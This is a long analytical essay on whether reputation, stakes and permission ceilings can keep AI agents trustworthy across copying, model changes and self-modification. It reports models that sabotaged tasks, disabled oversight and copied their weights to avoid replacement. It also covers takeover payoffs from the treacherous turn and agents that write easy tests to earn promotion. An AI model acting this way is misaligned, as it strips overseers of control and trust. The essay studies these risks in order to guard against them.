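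The paper's simulations mostly use θ = 0.7, f = 0.06 and a restart cost of 0.05, with a level and maturity of 0.01 after a restart. For the slow-moving case, its formulas give these values:

| | β = 0.9 | β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty at a volume of 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Betrayal at a volume of 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Honesty at a volume of 1 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Betrayal at a volume of 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

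Betrayal becomes profitable at a volume of about 0.45 when β is 0.9, but it is never profitable when β is 0.95. A modest difference in patience therefore determines whether reputation deters betrayal, and clients can't observe an agent's patience. In the model, β is closer to 1 for agents whose clients arrive more often. It would be lower for a principal that plans to close its business soon, and clients may not know about the plan.

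The formulas that assume reputations change slowly closely match the full simulation when each round replaces 0.1% of the old reputation with new information. As that share rises towards 20%, the formulas become less accurate, and a better reputation can raise temptation for some agents and lower it for others.

The simulations also compare making an agent start again under a new identity after a betrayal with letting it keep its old identity and a bad rating. Starting again generally deters more, despite Friedman and Resnick's warning about new names, because the old identity keeps its maturity and one bad rating barely affects a long record. If each round replaces 10% of the old score, an agent with a level and maturity of 0.9 loses only about 5% of its volume after a betrayal. Scoring methods that protect honest agents from a single false complaint also soften the penalty for a real betrayal.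 To deter a serious breach, a gatekeeper needs to treat it as a reason for exclusion rather than average it with the agent's other ratings.

### Stakes and their price

A stake works even on an agent that doesn't care about the future, because the agent loses it immediately if it betrays. In the single-round example, suppose the agent forgoes income worth 2% of the stake by locking it up. At the highest volume, the stake that makes honesty and betrayal equally profitable is (0.5 − 0.05 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.02), or about 0.36 of the volume. If the agent also values future business, a smaller stake can be enough. *Tempting the Agent* tests stakes of up to 30% of volume with β at 0.9 and slow-moving reputations. As the stake rises, betrayal eventually becomes unprofitable at every level of reputation.

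Honest agents pay for this protection because their stake is locked up and can't earn money elsewhere. If it could earn more than 1 − β per round, where β measures the agent's patience, a larger stake can increase the temptation to cheat for agents with a lot of business. In the slow-moving case, this never makes an honest agent dishonest as long as the cost of holding the deposit stays below the fee. The paper leaves larger stakes to future work but suggests they could backfire by making honest work unprofitable.

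Stakes can also lower the quality of honest work. A better reputation brings an agent more business, but that business is less profitable when it requires a larger deposit, so the agent has less reason to work hard. The proof assumes that the agent never betrays anyone, so it leaves out the benefit of deterrence. *Tempting the Agent* therefore recommends the smallest stake that prevents betrayal. It also finds that a longer record encourages effort, but that effort falls as an agent's ratings improve, because further improvements bring in less new business.

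The model assumes that an agent that betrays its clients always loses its stake, but in practice someone has to notice the betrayal and prove it. Suppose the agent in the single-round example loses its stake and pays the restart cost only if its peers catch it. If they catch half of all betrayals, the stake has to rise from 0.36 to about 0.83 of the volume. If they catch one in ten, it has to be 5.5 times the volume, and the deposit would cost an honest agent 0.11 per unit of volume, more than twice its fee. A larger stake can't make up for very poor detection, because honest agents would leave the market before the stake was large enough to deter betrayal.

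Someone also needs the authority to take the deposit. Friedman and Resnick prefer entry fees to forfeitable deposits because a fee doesn't require anyone to rule on whether a player misbehaved. However, the fee is the same whether an agent plans one small fraud or a large one.

Stakes work better for payments than for software. In the model, θ can't exceed 1, so a thief can take no more than the client handed over. The gain from a back door in software has no such limit. To deter an agent from installing one, the stake would have to exceed what the agent or its principal could gain, which depends on who else uses the software and who would pay for access. The stake wouldn't have to cover all the harm, but one that only matches the gain could leave most victims without compensation.

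### When an agent no longer needs its peers

In all these calculations, an agent that misbehaves still has to return to the same market. The threat of a bad reputation fails if misbehaving gives the agent enough power to do without other people's trust. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn" in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In his scenario, an AI cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates more as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it attacks without warning and starts to reshape the world to fit its own values.

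In Bostrom's story, researchers carefully test an AI in a closed environment. Smarter versions of earlier systems had fewer accidents, so everyone has concluded that intelligence makes machines safer. The new AI's behaviour makes the researchers more confident with every improvement, and they let it out. Their evidence was accurate, but it all came from the period when cooperation was in the AI's interest.

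The Alignment Forum's *Treacherous Turn*, a short explainer, describes the change in economic terms. An agent does best by trading and coordinating with others until it is able enough to get more by force. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per round with its peers' trust and could take 10 points per round without it. If a takeover succeeds with probability s, a failed one leaves the agent with nothing, and the agent discounts each later round by a factor β, then the takeover is worth 10s/(1 − β) and honesty is worth 1/(1 − β). The takeover is therefore worth more whenever s is above 10%, however patient the agent is. In an ordinary market, patience makes an agent more trustworthy because it values its future business, but here it only makes it easier for the agent to wait until s is high enough.

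Bostrom gives two variations in which the AI doesn't need a long-term plan to protect itself. An AI might not mind being shut down if it expects its designers to build a successor with the same goals. It could then malfunction in a way that reassures them, so that they trust the next system more. Threatening its reputation would not deter it, since it would have sacrificed that reputation on purpose. Another AI might build a good record by sincerely trying to make its sponsor happy, giving helpful answers and earning money until it realises that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

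One response is to grant authority in smaller steps, so that no single step makes betrayal worthwhile. In the table's example with β at 0.9, the market could limit each agent to a volume of 0.44, however good its reputation. An effect ceiling would serve the same purpose. The prospect of promotion also gives an agent more to lose, although this incentive disappears at the last step. But a small additional permission can greatly increase what an agent is able to do. If the coding agent can rewrite its own instructions, one short change might make it much more capable, and nobody may know beforehand how much. Small steps therefore help most when someone can estimate what the agent could gain at the next one.

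Financial stakes offer less protection against an agent that can take whatever it wants, because it doesn't need its deposit back. The deposit might still deter the agent's principal, who has to live with the consequences, but only if the principal can stop the agent.

### Giving an AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that punishment is a weak threat against human-level AI systems under current law because they already have little to lose. An AI is its owner's property. If its goals overlap 40% with the owner's and a replacement's would overlap 80%, the owner has a strong reason to switch it off or reprogram it. An AI that expects this loses little by misbehaving. A coding agent with a perfect record also has little to lose if its principal will replace it as soon as a better model comes out.

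Salib and Goldstein propose letting such AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Humans might, for example, give an AI computing power in exchange for a cure for a type of cancer. Both sides gain from each trade, and a court can enforce it. A contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, because the side that was destroyed could not sue. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a simple right not to be switched off would work. Such a right would benefit the AI but disadvantage humans, so the AI could expect humans to withdraw it as soon as that suited them.

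They give the example of a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that each side has a 50% chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both do better under any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%. If the AI's chance of winning were 90%, it could expect 72% and humans 8%. Peace could still be better for both, but humans might find the terms hard to accept. If the AI were certain to win and the war destroyed nothing, it would have no reason to make a deal.

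Salib and Goldstein accept this limit. Their argument concerns AIs of moderate power, which might escape human control but would run a real risk in a fight. They expect that range to be wide, because even an AI that is better than humans at everything could gain by leaving less valuable work to them. Humans might maintain its server farms while it uses its computing power for something more profitable. This works only if the resources humans need to do some useful job, including the energy and land they live on, are worth less to the AI than the resources it would use to do the job itself. Otherwise, the AI would lose by keeping humans alive.

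Rights could also make an AI more dangerous, since it could spend its wealth on weapons, influence or improving itself. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law should recognise an AI's property and contracts only while it refrains from using its resources to increase its ability to harm humans. This resembles a reputation gate, with courts in place of peers. The AI would have assets to lose, but a court must be able to take them away, and the AI becomes harder to sanction as it gets richer.

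The legal scholar Robert Ellickson found that informal norms and reputation can settle disputes in small, close-knit communities. Salib and Goldstein think an economy of advanced AIs would be too large, complex and impersonal for this, and that new legal rules would have to support cooperation between strangers. This is a reason to expect reputation to work better among a dozen agents that share a code repository than in an open market with thousands of principals.

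### Whose reputation is it?

*Tempting the Agent* models a single decision-maker that earns the fees, chooses whether to cheat and suffers the consequences. With a deployed AI agent, these roles can be split between the agent and its principal. The coding agent's principal receives the money and loses future business, but the agent decides what to do with a failing test. A principal that orders a fraud still fits the model well. But if an honest principal's agent misbehaves on its own, the principal loses reputation for a breach it didn't choose.

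Some language models can respond to reputation as the theory predicts, as the reasoning models did in Zhu and colleagues' donation games. But the prompts there told the agents to care only about their own points, so the result shows only that a model can pursue a good reputation when its instructions make one valuable. The same model might not consider its reputation while repairing software, where its task is to make the tests pass. A habit of helping, like the one GPT-4o mini seemed to have, might prevent more misconduct than an incentive would, but a model restrained by habit isn't being deterred by the threat to its reputation.

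Models can also act on what they expect to happen to them. Salib and Goldstein describe two studies in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. To avoid this, the models made subtle mistakes on purpose, tried to switch off oversight, or copied what they believed were their own weights to another server. These were older models in staged scenarios, and trying to preserve a goal isn't the same as valuing a good reputation. But an agent that wants to preserve its goals has a practical reason to look trustworthy as long as it needs others' approval.

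For now, deterrence works more dependably on principals than on agents. Principals own the money that a market could hold as a stake, and a company's name usually outlasts any one version of its software. A principal that stands to lose business has a reason to test its agent, limit the agent's access and replace it if it causes complaints. Over time, this could leave the market with better-behaved agents even if no agent cared about its own reputation. However, replacement works best against faults common enough for someone to notice. If an agent behaves well in a million small jobs and then breaks the rules for one large gain, its principal has no reason to replace it until after the breach.

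## Whether a reputation survives copying, updating and self-modification

Suppose the coding agent has 18 good reports and 2 bad ones, and its principal moves it to a newer language model. Every report is accurate, but each describes work that the old model did. Whether the agent should keep its score of 0.86 depends on what the reports are about. They could be about the weights, the working system of model, memory and tools, the account that the agent uses, or the principal. It makes no difference which until something changes:

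| The record belongs to | New model | Fork into two copies | Return to an old version | Sale of the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | The record ends | Both copies have it | The old weights' record applies again | Nothing changes |
| The working system | The record describes a system that no longer exists | Both copies start with it, then diverge | The old record applies only if memory and tools go back too | The record applies until the buyer changes the system |
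| The account | The record continues | One copy keeps it, or both share it | The record continues | The buyer gets it |
| The principal | The record continues | It covers both copies | The record continues | The seller keeps it |

A reputation attached to a model's weights is easy to define, since a digital fingerprint identifies the exact file. But thousands of principals may run agents on the same model, and one agent's offence would count against all of them. The reputation would also stay the same when the coding agent rewrites its own instructions, which is the change that a gate on self-modification most needs to catch. With a commercial model, outsiders can't check the fingerprint, and Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governable Individuals* that suppliers replace the models behind a stable name on their own schedules.

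Treating the whole working system as the agent is closer to how people talk about agents, but someone has to decide how much of it can change before it counts as a new one. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, in *How to Count AIs*, compare this to the ship of Theseus, whose planks are all replaced one by one. An agent may get new weights, then new instructions, then new memories, and no single step obviously turns it into a different agent.

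In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) define an agent as its identity record, memory and code, including prompts and tools. They treat the model as a replaceable part, like the computer it runs on. Their software, Enoch, moved an established agent to another computer, from Codex to Claude, and from one chat service to another. The agent kept its memories and the numbers of its past tasks. Zhao and Zhao claim only that records and unfinished work carry over. They do not claim that the agent behaves as it did before, which someone relying on its reputation would want to know.

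Zhao and Zhao's definition also needs a rule for copies. If someone copies the agent's files to a second server, both copies have the same identifier and memories. Zhao and Zhao therefore let only one copy at a time hold the authority to act as the agent. A malicious copy with its own working passwords could ignore this rule until outside services cancelled them.

### Records that someone can sell

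In ERC-8004, the blockchain registry for agents, the reputation record belongs to an account. Under the text of the standard, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, each agent registers under a number and lists the addresses of its services. In a forum thread about the proposal, also titled *ERC-8004*, an AI developer objected that the agent's signature doesn't cover its language model, even though a different model can make the agent behave very differently. A principal can therefore replace the model without affecting the score.

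The registration is also a token that its owner can transfer. According to RNWY, a vendor of a competing identity system, the reputation stays with the agent's number after a transfer, not with the original owner. A fraudster could buy an account with two years of positive feedback, connect it to different software, and use the account's privileges the same day.

*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed extension of the standard, would make the tokens impossible to transfer, so that nobody could sell a reputation to a successor that hadn't earned it. Control of the agent could still pass to someone else. Ethernal's *What does it mean to sell an AI agent*, a vendor's blog post, describes a design where the token belongs to an account that the token itself controls, so nobody can sell it. The agent's operators can still transfer their access to others, and the agent keeps the same address,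 job history and reputation.

Some buyers want the agent itself as well as its name. *ERC-7857* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to transfer an agent's token together with the private data that represents its capabilities. The agent's record from before the sale would then be a fair guide to how it performs on the day it is sold, but not to what its new owner will tell it to do.

### Thin and thick identity

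Arbel and colleagues say the law will need two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity ties every act of an AI to a human principal. "Thick" identity tells AI agents apart as lasting units with stable, coherent goals.

In their example, someone lets Claude improve a slow home internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, consults a service that runs on another company's model, and works with small open-source agents that examine nearby access points. Three months later, the FBI arrives because one of the agents used a defence contractor's network without permission. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection. Thin identity would establish whose agent it was, while thick identity would establish whether the 18 Claudes are one agent or 18, and which of them to punish.

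Thin identity works well for a record of principals, because the same company remains responsible when its agent gets a new model, is forked or returns to an old version, and a register of owners can show when an agent was sold. But a company with 1,000 agents would have only one reputation, so a new agent would start with trust it hadn't earned, and one careless team could cause all the others to lose their permissions. Principals also can't foresee or monitor every decision their agents make. Arbel and colleagues compare relying on thin identity alone to a legal system that could punish Walmart for an employee's killing spree but could not punish the employee.

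Thick identity has to follow the agents' goals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, blaming Anna never deters her. If each twin is satisfied as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will confess to everything so that Betty can carry on. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and punish both in the second. Two forks of the coding agent present the same problem, because if they share a goal, one can ruin its own reputation to advance that goal while the other continues to work.

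Training can affect how a model regards its copies. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models on short dialogues about what "I" refers to. Depending on the version, "I" meant the model's weights, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues expressed no wishes or intentions. Hao and Ho then asked each version to approve a plan that would shut it down and give its work to an identical deployment. The original models approved 47% of the time, those trained to identify with their weights 74%, and those trained to identify with their goal 95%. When the replacement was an unrelated model, those trained to identify with their weights approved only 18% of the time.

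These are answers to hypothetical questions after special training, so they don't show how deployed agents would behave. But they suggest that the threat of suspending one copy may do little to deter a model that regards the other copies as itself.

Outsiders can't easily sort agents by their goals, because two agents may behave alike for different reasons. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose the "A-corp", a company that AIs run and identified humans own. It holds money and computing power, and each of its official acts carries its digital certificate. An AI manager could lose these assets if it shares control with agents whose goals differ from its own, so it has a reason to carefully choose and audit the agents it shares control with. Badly organised A-corps run out of resources and close, so over time the survivors should behave like single agents with coherent goals.

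A reputation attached to an A-corp could survive any number of new models and copies, because the assets at risk stay with the A-corp. Changes of owner would take effect only once they were publicly recorded, so customers could discount the old reputation after a sale. The weak point is that an AI manager has to recognise which agents share its goals, which is about as hard for it as for an outsider. Competition also removes a badly organised A-corp only after it has failed, which is too late if the failure is a back door in widely used software.

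### Restoring an old version

Even if the maintainers know whom to hold responsible, the old reports may no longer predict the agent's behaviour. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested this with an agent whose self-description, the file defining what kind of agent it is, was edited and then restored. The original file specified careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and the edited version specified short, decisive answers with few caveats.

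The experiment compared four conditions:

- Control: the original file and no memories.
- Edit only: the edited file and no memories.
- Edit and memory: the edited file, plus memories from repeated interactions with users who rewarded speed and confidence.
- Reverted: the original file, with those memories still in place.

The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini and answered five questions about risky decisions, such as whether to install a security patch with incomplete information. GPT-4.1 scored the answers:

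| Quality scored | Control | Edit only | Edit and memory | Reverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive style | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Preference for action | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Thoroughness | 7.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Awareness of uncertainty | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Match with current self-description | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 3.6 |

Restoring the file only partly reversed the change in the agent's behaviour. The score for decisive style had risen from 2.0 to 7.0, and 3.4 points of that increase (68%) remained after the file was restored. A maintainer who compared only the two versions of the file would have concluded that the agent was as careful as before.

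This test is very small, with only five questions, one model family and a language model as judge. It also lacks a comparison with an agent that met the same impatient users but never had its file edited. Memories of those users might have made that agent just as decisive, which would suggest that the users' preferences caused the change, rather than any lasting effect of the edit. Either way, the practical problem for a reputation is the same, because the agent now behaves differently from the one that earned the record.

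Tallam followed up with a pilot on GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which used ten tasks and measured how far each answer's meaning moved from the control answer. After the reversal, about 78% of the shift remained in GPT-4o mini and 80% in Claude Haiku. But the memories were 50 unrelated technical questions and answers, and Tallam acknowledges that any extra text in the prompt might have changed the answers this much. The pilot also compared each control answer with itself, so it didn't measure how much two ordinary answers to the same question differ.

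Clearing the memory along with the file might solve the problem, though the agent would also forget anything useful it had learned. Even a complete restoration doesn't undo everything the agent did. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that improve themselves, can rewind an agent to an earlier point and restore the files it changed, but can't undo a web request the agent has already sent. If the coding agent leaked a password last week, returning to last month's version should not remove the complaint.

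### Changing the model

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, measured how an agent's behaviour changes when it keeps its instructions and memories but gets a new model. They call a change "identity drift" if it exceeds the variation between two runs of the same agent. Their agent was an office assistant with four principles, such as following policy even when it is inconvenient, and memories of three occasions when it had resisted pressure to cut corners.

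They ran this assistant on three models, GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in 5,760 tests using situations from 12 regulated fields. In each test, the assistant first said how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. It then chose from a list of actions, and had to choose again after someone challenged its decision.

With the persona and memories in place, the assistant followed the rules after the challenge in 97.1% of cases on Gemma, 94.5% on DeepSeek and 93.8% on GLM. Gemma's lead over the other two was probably not due to chance, but the difference between DeepSeek and GLM could have been. When asked beforehand, every model promised strong or absolute compliance in every test, so an agent's own assurance that nothing has changed is not a useful check. Compliance also did not clearly change when the assistant was told that its infrastructure had changed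 but its identity and values had stayed the same.

Moving the assistant from Gemma to GLM would more than double its violation rate, from 2.9% to 6.2%. Peers would need to observe about 600 such decisions on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, far more than the coding agent's 20 reports.

The persona and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but made no measurable difference to GLM or DeepSeek. Instructions that made an agent trustworthy on one model may therefore do little on another.

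Kang and colleagues tested only three models on one set of multiple-choice questions and didn't correct for multiple comparisons. The gap between Gemma and DeepSeek might be as small as 0.1 points. But the similar results for GLM and DeepSeek don't prove that one could take over the other's record. Two models can break different rules equally often, and a maintainer would care whether the violations were missing paperwork or leaked customer data.

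### Dividing a budget

Forking an agent can multiply its permissions even if both copies behave exactly like the original. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to spend up to 100 units and produces two modified versions of itself, each of which passes the check for new versions. If each inherits the original permission, they can spend 200 units between them, although nobody approved more than 100.

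Versions of an agent can also combine their permissions. If one version may read confidential data and the other may send messages outside the company, together they can leak the data, though neither could alone. *L3M* gives a fork permissions no wider than those of its source, which limits each fork but does not by itself limit the forks' combined permissions.

Zhu and Wang's solution, "authorization succession", treats each version as a new generation with its own serial number, one recorded parent, and a fingerprint of its code and settings. A ledger outside the agents' control keeps track of what each generation may do. A fork then works as follows:

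1. The ledger calculates what the parent has left. If it has spent 30 of its 100 units, 70 remain.
2. Each child gets a share, and the shares can't add up to more than 70. If only one agent at a time may hold a certain permission, at most one child gets it.
3. Someone independent of whoever proposed the new versions approves each child.
4. In a single step, the ledger retires the parent and activates the children.

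The last step has to deactivate the parent and activate the children in one indivisible operation. If the ledger activated the children first and then crashed, the parent could continue to spend alongside them. When a principal replaces an agent with one successor, the same rule prevents the old and new versions from both being active.

Restoring an old version also creates a new generation, even if its code is identical. If the agent has spent 60 of its 100 units when its principal restores last month's version, the restored agent can have at most 40, because the other 60 are still spent. It also needs fresh approval, so it can't reuse permissions that someone has since revoked.

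The ledger can revoke a whole family by marking its common ancestor. Every descendant, including any that was offline during the revocation, is then refused at its next controlled action. A descendant can regain permission only through a new grant that doesn't derive from the old one.

In tests, a prototype made the expected decision in all 32 prepared cases with both methods of connecting it to agents. The accompanying proofs assume that every controlled action goes through the ledger's checks and that every fork is recorded. The proofs cover permissions but not the quality of a child's work, which whoever approves it must judge.

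### Dividing a reputation

Money is easy to divide because spending uses it up, but a reputation is partly information, which two agents can use without either having less. Right after a fork, the coding agent's 20 reports apply equally well to both identical copies, so splitting the reports between them would discard part of what the maintainers know. With nine good reports and one bad one each, two copies would score 0.83 instead of 0.86. With 20 copies, each would score only 0.63, not far above a newcomer's 0.5, even though the agent had become no less reliable.

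A reputation also gives an agent influence and something to lose, and these survive copying less well. If reviewers' votes count in proportion to their scores, a principal can double its influence by running the same program twice. Copying also weakens deterrence. If one copy installs a back door and loses its reputation, but the other has a separate record, the principal can send the same customers to the other copy and may lose almost nothing.

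Limits on individual agents become less effective for the same reason. With the figures from *Tempting the Agent* and a β of 0.9, honesty is slightly better than betrayal for an agent limited to a volume of 0.44. Two forks with that limit can handle 0.88 together. If the principal has both betray their clients and then restarts with a single new agent, it can expect about 0.57, compared with 0.53 from honesty.

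A workable rule would therefore let both forks cite the 20 old reports but keep their combined permissions within the parent's. A serious breach by one would also count against the other, at least until evidence showed that they behaved differently. Zhu and Wang's ledger already allows permissions to be revoked jointly or separately, since revoking the parent's grant disables both children and revoking one child's grant leaves the other active.

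Shared blame is unfair to a fork that has since developed differently, perhaps under another principal. The community could reduce the shared blame as the copies diverge, but then a principal could protect its second copy with a few superficial changes. The case for treating a fork separately is stronger if it has moved to an unrelated principal, provided that someone has checked that the two principals really are unrelated.

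### Continuing the record or starting again

Qin and colleagues argue that an agent should keep one identity while it learns. They write about robots, whose owners want them to learn from experience. If every lesson made a robot a new individual, no robot would have a history, and nobody could trace an accident back to the decisions that led to it.

They therefore attach the identity to a signed commitment, which states the robot's purpose, what it must not do, its powers and capabilities, how its memory is organised, which bodies it may use, and who may update it. A digital fingerprint of this document identifies the robot. Its weights, memories and skills can change as long as it stays within the commitment, and a log records the changes. Widening the commitment requires the operator's signature. It also changes the fingerprint, as does switching to a new supplier for the model.

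A robot that learns to grip lower because a glass shelf bends has improved within its limits. If it generalizes the lesson into a rule that it may override grip limits whenever it is uncertain, it has given itself a new power. Software between the robot and its motors would check the effect of each action and block any action outside the commitment, regardless of what the robot had learned.

This identity is useful for attributing actions, but it doesn't mean the robot will behave as before. Qin and colleagues say that good conduct is evidence about the past and can't establish what an agent has authority to do next. In their tests, a set of behavioural questions failed to distinguish two leading models, so they don't expect testing to catch every substitution. They also disclose that they built AEROS, their main example. The guarantee depends on software that correctly judges the effect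 of every action. They list this as an open problem for actions that nobody has defined in advance.

Other designs start over with a new identity when an agent produces a descendant. In *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), a clone or fork also gets new keys and its own memory and permissions. Its family has a signed history of releases and incidents, but good standing only makes a family easier to find and gives it no control over its descendants. In *Code Is the Body* (2026), the software similarly copies the parent's code, writes a new identity and a permanent record of the parent, and runs the child's inherited tests. The child is created only if it passes.

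Giving a descendant a new identity prevents it from presenting its parent's good conduct as its own, but it also lets bad agents start again. An agent with 2 good reports and 8 bad ones has a score of 0.25, and a fresh start would raise it to 0.5. If self-modification were enough to get a fresh start, the agent could get that higher score by editing itself.

To avoid this, the community could count good reports from before a major change at half their value and bad ones in full. The coding agent's score would fall from 0.86 to 0.77, and the cheat's from 0.25 to 0.18. The fraction is arbitrary, but tests like those of Kang and colleagues could help set it. The discount could be smaller when the old and new versions make the same decisions under pressure.

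This rule also penalises useful updates. If a security fix counts as a major change, a principal may postpone it to protect the agent's score, or install it without telling anyone. Requiring a signature for each new model makes concealment itself a breach, but somebody still has to detect it, and peers who have seen only a few dozen of the agent's decisions probably won't.

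## What a good record can justify

If the coding agent had never changed and the maintainers had reviewed all 300 of its merges without finding a breach, its Beta score would be 301/302, or 0.997. That record would be good evidence that the agent can repair this project's software under supervision, but much weaker evidence about what it would do if it could merge changes without review, publish releases or rewrite its own instructions.

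### What 300 clean tasks show

After n independent tasks with no breach, an agent's true breach rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence (the statistical "rule of three"). For 300 tasks, that is about 1%.

The rule gives the highest breach rate at which a clean record would not be surprising. An agent with a breach rate of p has a (1 − p)^n chance of completing n tasks without a breach, which falls to 5% when p is close to 3/n. If 1,000 agents each broke the rules in 1% of their tasks, about 49 would still have a clean record after 300 tasks, and a gate that required only a clean record would promote all 49.

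Rarer breaches are even harder to rule out. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, an agent would need 30,000 clean tasks. At ten merges a day, that would take more than eight years, and few agents would run on the same model for that long.

These figures assume that reviewers notice every breach. If they notice only one in ten, the true rate could be as high as about 10% after 300 apparently clean tasks. The figures also assume that the tasks are independent. If the agent made 30 routine fixes and applied each to ten files, its record is closer to 30 tasks than to 300, and the true rate could again be as high as about 10%.

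The rule applies only to tasks of the same kind, and the maintainers reviewed all 300 merges. A defender of the gate could argue that reviewed and unreviewed merges are the same kind of task. That is reasonable for honest mistakes, since a careless agent is probably careless either way, but not for an agent that behaves well because somebody is checking.

Routine success can hide growing danger. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a power-grid controller that keeps adapting to typical loads. Its everyday performance improves while its safety margin for rare emergencies shrinks, so its record would keep looking better until the first emergency.

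### A ceiling that no record can raise

Besides competence and authority, Zhang and Zhang distinguish affordance, which is what an agent's tools make possible. The coding agent might know how to publish a release (competence) and have a command-line tool that can do it (affordance), but still lack authority if the publishing service rejects its password. A good record is mainly evidence of competence. It doesn't show that the agent would resist a malicious instruction hidden in a file, or that a new tool is as safe as the one it replaced.

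They therefore propose that a permission should fix three things from the start:

- The effect ceiling is the full set of effects that the agent could ever have under this permission.
- The initial authority is the part of that set which the agent can use on the first day.
- The transition envelope lists the kinds of change that the permission survives.

For the coding agent, the ceiling might include reading the repository, running tests locally and merging to the development branch. At first, the agent can only read, run tests and propose changes. After 300 clean merges, the software that manages its permissions proposes letting it merge to the development branch without review and also publish releases.

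Under the rule for such proposals, the agent gets only the proposed authority that falls within its ceiling. This is written P = P′ ∩ B, where P is the authority the agent gets, P′ is the proposed authority and B is the ceiling. Merging is in both sets, so the agent gets that power if it has met the conditions for it. Publishing is outside the ceiling, so the agent doesn't get it unless the principal grants a new permission, however long the agent's record becomes. The agent's authority can shrink at any time without evidence.

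The transition envelope works independently of the ceiling. Suppose the envelope covers new memories about the project's coding style but not a change of model. If the supplier replaces the model, the monitor (the software that enforces the permission) suspends the permission before the agent's next controlled action, even if the agent asks for nothing new. The principal never evaluated the agent with the replacement model.

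Zhang and Zhang describe six classes of change that can make a permission outdated. Applied to the coding agent, they look like this:

| What changes | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | The agent gets a new model or a new rule for when to run the tests | Evaluate the agent again, and continue only if the envelope covers the change |
| Capability | Its test tool starts sending results to a remote service | Recalculate its authority, then reduce it or request a narrow new permission |
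| Delegation | It creates a helper agent to prepare releases | Give the helper only the authority its subtask needs |
| Task or phase | It moves from testing to publishing | Require separate approval for the new phase |
| Trust context | It stores a comment from an unknown contributor as a lasting rule | Track where the rule came from, and review it before any high-impact action |
| Enforcement | It gains access to the settings of its own approval system | Stop, and require any such change to come from outside the agent's control |

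The classes overlap, since a stored comment that becomes an instruction changes both the trust context and the control state. A change of task or phase is the easiest to miss, because the agent's digital fingerprint stays the same.

### What the ceiling guarantees

The main mathematical result, the non-amplification theorem, states that no change to an agent can extend its effects beyond the ceilings that its user has issued. It needs four assumptions:

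1. Every controlled effect has to pass through the monitor.
2. An action never does more than the request that the monitor checked.
3. All authority in use, including any that the agent has passed to helpers, lies within a ceiling that the user issued.
4. The agent can't alter the monitor.

An action's real effects lie within its request, the request lies within the agent's current authority, and that authority lies within the ceiling. This proof doesn't use the agent's record, so the limit holds even if every rating is false.

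A counterexample shows what happens when the second assumption fails. The coding agent's software reloads its settings without notifying the monitor, and the test tool now sends its output to an outside server. When the agent asks to run the tests, the monitor allows the request because it is familiar, and private data leaves the company. The monitor has followed its rules correctly, and the leak can recur with every test.

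Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem covers only individual effects, so an agent, or two forks together, could still leak a secret by combining permissions. It also doesn't cover an action's purpose. A merge that contains a back door and one that fixes a bug are both changes to a file on the development branch, so a ceiling that permits one permits the other. Whoever sets the ceiling therefore has to consider the worst use of each permission as well as the intended one.

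In practice, the first assumption may be the hardest to meet. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and identified two main unresolved gaps: enforcement at the moment an agent acts, and limits on the combined effects of many permitted actions. Zhang and Zhang offer a formal model but no measurements, so it is not yet known how often real permissions outlast the conditions they were granted under, or how often a strict envelope would interrupt harmless work.

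### Evidence that the agent can produce itself

Zhang and Zhang object to pure reputation gates because an agent that produces the evidence for its own promotion partly controls its own privileges. Suppose the coding agent may publish releases once it has passed 300 tests, and it writes those tests itself. It can then qualify by writing easy ones.

Their formal test is whether any behaviour open to the agent would produce the required evidence. If an agent can earn every step on a ladder of permissions in this way, the ladder guarantees no more security than its top step. A malicious agent on the lowest step may have little authority today, but it can climb to the top by its own efforts. The ladder can guarantee a tighter limit only if promotion depends on something the agent can't bring about, such as an independent audit, a human signature or a test it can't run on itself.

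Because peers write the ratings, a careless agent is less likely to qualify by accident through reputation than through test logs. But an agent that plans a treacherous turn can earn honest praise until it has the power it wants, so even perfectly accurate ratings don't limit how much power it can gain. Gong and colleagues also note that AI systems may behave differently when they expect an evaluation, which weakens any record that an agent earned under observation.

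### Systems that rewrite themselves

The case for a reputation gate is weakest for self-modification, and current research systems show why. The theoretical Gödel machine would change itself only if it could prove that the change was an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with testing. Its designers let agents edit their own code but not the process that maintains the archive of agents and selects which ones to modify next (*Darwin Godel Machine*, 2025).

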